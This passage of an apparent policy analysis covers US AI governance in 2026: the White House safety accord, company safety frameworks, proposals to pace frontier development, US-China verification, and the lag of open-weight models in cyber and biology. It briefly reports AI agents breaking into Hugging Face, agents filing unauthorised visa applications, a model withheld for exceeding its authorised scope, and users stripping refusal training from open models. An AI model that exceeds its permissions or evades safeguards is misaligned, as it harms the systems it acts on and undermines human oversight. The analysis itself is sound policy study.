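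The legal argument is that hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, so a prosecutor doesn't need an AI law to charge someone who uses a chatbot to break into a water company. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, applies similar reasoning to developers whose AI hacks websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

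### What early rules could cost

A law written too early may regulate the wrong thing. In 2023, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, but in April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it in its safety framework. A law that had copied Madry's list would still require companies to test for persuasion. OpenAI may have been wrong to drop it, but a company can correct such a mistake in weeks, while Congress may need years to amend a law.

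Rules can also favour the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. The state laws on frontier models largely avoid this by exempting smaller companies from their main duties.

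Developers of open-weight models can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or close a user's account, however much they spend, so a law that required either would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has released many such models, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing models would not keep them from China and would concentrate power in a few companies.

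Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Suppose drugs discovered with AI would save 10,000 lives a year, and a rule delays them by six months, leading to 5,000 deaths. A pandemic like COVID-19 kills about 7 million people, so the rule would still save lives on average if it had more than a one in 1,400 chance of preventing one. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the calculation doesn't settle the argument. It is easier to judge whether a particular rule would delay medicine at all. Requiring a licence before release might, but a duty to publish test results and report incidents hardly would.

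The argument about China has a similar limit. A law that held American developers back by three months would halve a six-month lead over Chinese developers. But a law could delay a model's release without delaying research, and a duty to protect models against theft would help preserve the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and avoid concentrating power in a few companies, but they still recommend giving the government more information about what AI developers are doing.

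### The accord of 29 September

Trump's meeting with the executives produced the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord describes four layers of control at each company:

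- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

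The outside auditor could be the most useful of these. However, the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter designed to block half of all dangerous requests would pass if it blocked half. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raises a similar objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), complaining that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

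Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. That would go further than an audit, but the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* mentions only an external auditor or evaluator.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, objects that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, so nobody can prove that a company has broken the statement. He is right about that sentence, but the accord also includes the words "each of our companies are committed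 to doing this", which is closer to a promise.

The difference matters for how the government could enforce the accord. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. For a first deception, the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it unless it later breaks the order. The threat of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI regulation, pointed out that the accord doesn't define "robust internal controls", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

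Mehta thinks companies have better reasons to comply than fear of the FTC. They want sceptical customers to trust their products, and many of their employees are worried. But similar motives existed in 2023, when companies made comparable promises to President Biden. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

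The accord could also create the moat that Ferguson fears. Its text allows the four layers to become law later. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories would then have written rules they already satisfy, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay for the whole system. This is a reasonable warning about copying the accord into law, though exempting small companies would address much of it.

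### From promises to deadlines

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), at its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, but not finance.

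The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering making such reporting compulsory. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. So the official in charge of the voluntary approach already sees a possible need for at least one binding rule.

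Another option is a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton may let the industry set one up to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one that can fine or expel them. But the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, supervises it. An AI organisation without that legal support would have little power over a company that could leave.

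The first firm dates came on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the January date. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but an auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to find anything before the target date for the committee's review.

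### How a company's safety framework works

Some signatories had already made more detailed promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are published policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Both follow the same sequence as the frameworks Illinois requires: a threshold, a test, safeguards and a decision on whether to go ahead.

OpenAI, for example, adds protections such as filters and monitoring if a model might have reached its "High" threshold for biology. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development, because it could do harm before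 any customer uses it.

Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. In May 2025, the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as part of that year's precautionary tightening of biology safeguards. This is good evidence for the voluntary approach, because Anthropic accepted extra costs when no law required it to and no one had yet proved the danger.

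But in each case the same company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision. Under its 2025 version, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### A withheld model and a dropped pledge

In late September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, Nautilus reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and did not need a regulator's approval, so this is the strongest example of a company giving up sales because of its own tests.

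The example is less persuasive for other dangers. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. A model that helps one user in ten million make a pathogen may work perfectly for everyone else, so its developer may not have the same reason to withhold it. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it was under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in and an FTC investigation of several AI companies. Supporters can fairly cite the investigation as an example of existing law putting pressure on a developer. But outsiders heard about the tests only after OpenAI had decided, and they can't tell how often companies have released models despite bad results.

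Anthropic's change of policy is evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. In 2023 the company committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safeguards and regular reports on risk. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

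That reasoning may be correct, but it means the pledge is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to rush. Stopping is also expensive. Martin cites Anthropic's reported 2025 operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, and argues that companies will move money from capability to safety only if safety earns them as much. Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, as the Illinois law would have required, but that law would not have prevented the change.

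### What existing law reaches before the harm

Whether existing law is enough depends partly on when it applies. The table gives the position in the United States.

| Danger | Before serious harm | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on power or water | Breaking into a computer is a crime, even if the intruder never reaches the controls | Victims can sue a developer whose agent broke in without instructions |
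| Biological weapon | Trying to make one is a crime, and so is possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Victims can sue an AI company whose model helped without its knowledge |
| Financial disruption | Attempted fraud is a crime, and supervisors can make a bank fix weak controls | Victims of fraud can sue, but a crash caused by similar trading models may involve no offence |

Under existing criminal law, a person who sets out to make a biological weapon can go to prison for life without harming anyone. But these crimes generally require intent, which is easy to show for a terrorist but hard to show for a company that released a model carelessly. The threat of prison also does little to deter hackers whose government protects them or attackers who expect to die.

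The main remedy against careless developers is a lawsuit after the harm has occurred. Baker Botts reports that the task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, and a legal non-profit in California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If such cases succeed, the prospect of damages could make developers more careful. Damages work best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as a hacked website, and poorly for a pandemic, where it might also be impossible to prove which model had helped.

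Police also have to learn about a plot before they can stop it. An AI company may be the first to see one, when a customer asks how to make a pathogen, but American law generally doesn't require companies to report crimes their customers are planning. A narrow duty to report credible plans for mass violence would make existing criminal law more effective. It would do little to hinder innovation, but it would need a high threshold so that companies didn't report thousands of curious students to the police.

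## The case for slowing AI development by agreement

Banks, utilities and health agencies take years to change how they work, while AI developers release better models every few months. Under the British timetable, financial firms have until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption. A water company that replaces a twentieth of its controllers each year needs 20 years to replace them all. The new American policy on DNA screening takes full effect only in October 2027. People who want to slow AI development conclude that the other responses can't work without more time.

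The heads of the two leading developers have both made versions of this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

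The value of a delay depends on its length. In six weeks a bank can install a round of software fixes, but the water company would replace only about 0.6% of its controllers. A delay of at least a year would help much more, because American DNA screening and the EU's security rules for new equipment would be in force before the next big rise in ability. Even two years would be too short to complete the change of encryption. A slowdown also delays only abilities that nobody has built yet. Attackers keep the models they have, and open-weight developers, who are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, keep catching up.

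### From one company's delay to a treaty

Much of the support for a slowdown comes from inside the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but they didn't ask for a slowdown yet.

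Amodei did ask for that on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, though without halting training, and proposes three steps:

- every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
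- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Others would forbid particular abilities or uses by setting red lines. A developer that reached a red line would have to stop, not just add safeguards as it would at a capability threshold. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss.

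The most drastic proposal is to halt AI development by treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless countries prevent it, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and gather AI chips at sites that inspectors can monitor. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

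| | One company's delay | Coordinated pacing | Red lines | Halt by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | OpenAI and Anthropic have each done it | Amodei; the employees' letter asks for the tools | Signatories of the 2025 call | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| What triggers it | An incident or the company's own judgement | A model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities | A forbidden ability or use | The treaty's entry into force |
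| Who verifies it | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Embedded evaluators and a regulator | Left to governments to decide | An international body that tracks chips |
| What ends it | The company is satisfied with its safeguards | The safeguards meet the required standard | Nothing, unless governments move the line | Confidence that more capable AI would be safe |
| Dangers cited | Misuse, theft of models and agents that hack | Cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption | Engineered pandemics, among others; attacks on infrastructure appear in its examples | Mainly loss of human control |

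None of these proposals is mainly about the financial system. The "economic disruption" in Amodei's essay means something much broader than a bank run. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would presumably affect banks and utilities too. The employees' letter starts from the automation of AI research. Red lines suit finance poorly because the harm can come from many similar trading models selling at once, even if no single model has an ability that anyone would ban.

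An agreement covering biology would be hard to enforce. The international convention that has banned biological weapons since 1975 has no inspectors. A red line against AI that helps people make such weapons would need the kind of test that took more than a year in Massachusetts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's pauses were responses to emergencies. After the July break-in, it paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI says the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and said it would resume only when confident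 in additional safeguards.

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which moves the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic may extend it. The company wants to use the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The delay doesn't affect the availability of current models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

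Press reports have partly confused this delay with two other measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but the essay and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both treat release separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause is the most relevant to attacks on power and water because it keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it. Limits on internal use are more relevant to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

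Amodei calls such delays costly, and he is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, since companies often miss schedules for ordinary reasons.

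### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Unlike a single six-week delay, such a rule could slow every new generation of models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

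A company that trains a new model every 120 days and immediately uses each one to build the next would produce about six models in two years. A 90-day wait before using each model would reduce that to three or four, and a 14-day wait to five. The effect would be smaller if the company kept improving its methods with an older model while it waited, so Anthropic's trial is better suited to working out the procedure than to slowing development.

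Governments could also limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, or bar them from training and deploying new models without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because a company that builds better safeguards could then go ahead sooner. A federal standards centre could decide when a pause was needed, if Congress gave it the power.

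Any such rule needs someone who can see what happens inside the company. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about voluntary evaluators, who can report a broken promise but can't stop a training run. Amodei's November plan partly answers his objection. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would let regulators block both releases and internal training.

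Evaluators' access and independence are also in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stronger measures, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Accenture therefore has the same reason to be lenient that auditors have under the Illinois law.

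### Checking a rival country

An agreement between the United States and China would need much more intrusive checks, because each government would expect the other to cheat. Inspectors could start by counting chips. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about three months. A data centre of that size needs tens of megawatts of electricity, so satellites and power records could help reveal it. The draft treaty's stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations would be harder to verify, because a run of that size would need only 300 such chips for the same period, and a government could hide those in an ordinary building.

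Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look much like one where AI agents are developing the next model. Inspectors could tell the difference by examining the software, but they could also steal secrets. Both governments would therefore have to trust monitoring equipment that revealed only the amount and type of computing. They would also need to test each other's most capable models, including secret ones, to check whether a red line had been crossed, and a model is far easier to copy and hide than a missile.

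The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process that would draw on arms control experience to design checks for rivals that have little trust in each other. The process would also give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards.

The US-China talks have not reached this stage. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump went to Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good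 practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control, and ensure the two countries alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The announced aims do not include a limit on training or a system of inspections. The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick explanation through it might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

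### Rivals, lost benefits and cartels

The usual objection is that rivals won't stop. Axios describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off if everyone slowed down but each gains by continuing while the others wait. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call and added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but not accidents inside the companies. A law that applied to every American developer would remove this dilemma within the United States, but the Trump administration opposes one.

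China is harder to deal with. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If American developers stopped while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would lose their lead in 6 to 12 months. At half speed, they would keep it for 12 to 24 months, but by then American progress would be only 6 to 12 months behind schedule. Unless China slows down too, the United States probably can't gain the "extra year or two" Amodei wants without losing its lead.

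According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, a slower frontier would slow them too. But these restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

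A slowdown also delays AI's benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the earlier example of drugs discovered with AI, a six-week delay would lead to about 1,150 deaths and a two-year delay to 20,000. The two-year delay would need more than a one in 350 chance of preventing a pandemic like COVID-19 to save lives on average. A longer delay therefore needs a stronger case. A slowdown would do less harm if scientists could keep using existing models, as they can during Anthropic's delay.

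Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object if every country took part. The question is useful because verifying compliance could ease the worry about authoritarian states but would not recover the benefits lost by pausing.

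The objection about cartels applies when companies make the agreement themselves. Competitors who agree to produce less usually do so to keep prices high, and American courts treat an agreement only to restrict output as illegal, whatever its motive. Holland & Knight warn that a joint promise to slow AI development could count as such an agreement. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own schedule, would be much safer legally but might not slow anyone down. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

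A pause ordered by a regulator avoids most of the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other. The American Conservative objects that regulation would also protect large companies from competition. But a limit that applied only at the frontier could help smaller developers, who could catch up while the leaders waited. They would lose that advantage if they had to pay for evaluators and audits long before their models approached the limit.

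## Whether limits on AI models last

A slowdown gives smaller developers time to catch up, and some of them publish their models' weights. If one company restricts a dangerous ability that soon appears in an open-weight model, the restriction only delays the harm. It may prevent the harm altogether if open models lack the ability for many years. Supporters of rules on developers and people who would rather strengthen defences disagree largely because they have different expectations of how long open models will take to catch up.

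When a restriction on an AI model lasts only a short time, most of its benefit comes from what defenders do with that time. Suppose, with invented figures, that once anyone can download a certain ability, attackers use it to carry out one successful attack a month, or 60 in five years. A four-month restriction prevents four of them, leaving 56. If banks and utilities use those four months to permanently halve the attackers' success rate, only 28 attacks succeed.

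### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many tests, was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

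Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are mostly longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on a simulated company network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI says the results don't extend to other abilities, such as biology, and can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

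CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier, but that its overall ability matched that of a model released six months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study put the lag in hacking ability at about 5.7 months.

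The newest figures are mixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. For general ability, Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

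| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably understate the lag. Raschka counts from the day a closed model was released publicly, although its developer may have had it privately for months. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on the private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard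 coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Whether limits last also depends on what counts as catching up. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. Yet CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. An attacker who can keep trying may need only occasional success. Ten independent attempts with a one-in-ten chance give a 65% chance of at least one success, although on a defended network the early failures could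 alert the defenders.

A lead of a few months can also mean a substantial difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long.

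### Safeguards on a downloaded model

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, and users can often remove any refusals it trained into the model.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for hacking help in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to work on ten exercises in exploiting software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training intact, so an attacker who removed that training could get more help than CAISI did.

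American rules have little effect on a developer like Z.ai. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025. Even if that kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would not pass the $500 million threshold in the state laws until 2028. The White House's voluntary framework for checking models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

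Removing dangerous material from the training data may be a more durable safeguard, and the designers of the AI-written bacteriophages did this with viruses that infect humans. In 2025, researchers from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and other institutions trained small language models without documents relevant to biological threats. The models resisted later attempts to teach them this material much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question. It is also uncertain how well the method would work on a frontier model, which may be able to infer some of what is missing.

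Removing documents from training data is less promising against hacking. Adrian and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability "emerged as a downstream consequence" of improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that sells a programming assistant can hardly remove programming from the training data. Filtering might lengthen the lag in biology, if open-weight developers adopt it, but probably not in hacking.

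### Theft and cheaper training

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model with almost no lag. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. Trusted-access programmes for Mythos and similar models carry less risk of such a leak because users normally send requests to the developer's computers and do not receive the weights.

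A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would not immediately help amateurs. But government hackers are among the people best able to use the model against a power grid, so protecting weights is worthwhile even if open models catch up within months.

Catching up can also take relatively little computation. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing its predecessor. Another Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, against 150 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, under a tenth of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American thresholds,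 so a law based on training computation can cover the first model to gain an ability but miss an open model that later matches it.

Distilling a rival's model, which means training on its answers, is another short cut. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking. One possible reason is that a developer can't copy answers the public version of a model refuses to give. If so, restricting an ability would also slow its spread to open models, which could then lag further behind on restricted abilities than they do on average.

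### An ability first reached in December 2026

If a closed model first reached a dangerous biological ability in December 2026 and open models lagged by four months, they would have it by April 2027, six months before NSTM-6, the new American policy on DNA screening, is in full force.

| Lag | Open models have the ability by | Time until full screening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | February 2027 | 8 months |
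| 4 months | April 2027 | 6 months |
| 7 months | July 2027 | 3 months |
| 10 months | October 2027 | None |

The longest cyber lag AISI measured in 2025 was ten months. None of these lags comes from a biology test, so the real date could fall outside the table. Bringing screening forward by six months would do as much to close the gap as lengthening the lag from four months to ten, and the government has more control over its own deadline than over Chinese developers.

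The same dates may leave too little time for long trials. If researchers began a repeat of the year-long Massachusetts trial in December 2026, open models could have the ability long before the results showed whether it helps beginners. Developers would have to base restrictions on quicker, less reliable tests, or restrict the ability before anyone had shown it to be dangerous.

### The model, the supplier or the target

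In finance, the best place to apply controls is usually the financial firm. Trading models that sell together and agents that move deposits don't need frontier abilities, and financial firms can run open models themselves. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. American rules on AI developers would not cover that use, but Revolut's supervisors can regulate it.

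Limits on models may give banks time to prepare for cyberattacks, but Adrian and colleagues warn that policymakers can't rely on "a narrow containment strategy alone." They put more weight on controls that limit how far a breach spreads. Open weights could even reduce one financial danger, because a bank with its own copy of a model can keep using it when an AI company has an outage or changes the model, though the bank then has to maintain the copy.

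Power and water companies also gain most from defending their own systems, because a barrier between office and plant networks works against an attacker using any model. Limits on models may still delay attackers long enough to be useful, since the best open model did much worse than the best closed ones in the Frenos tests that Yeni Şafak reports. But nobody can estimate that delay in months without the models' names.

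Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A water company can't install an update before receiving it, but the software maker can shorten this gap by sending out fixes sooner.

In biology, the DNA supplier is the most useful place to intervene, because screening works whichever model the customer used and a vaccine may come too late. But NSTM-6 leaves out many private buyers, and one failure could be catastrophic. Limits on models are therefore more valuable in biology than in finance or critical infrastructure, even if they last only months.

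### Whether open weights help defenders

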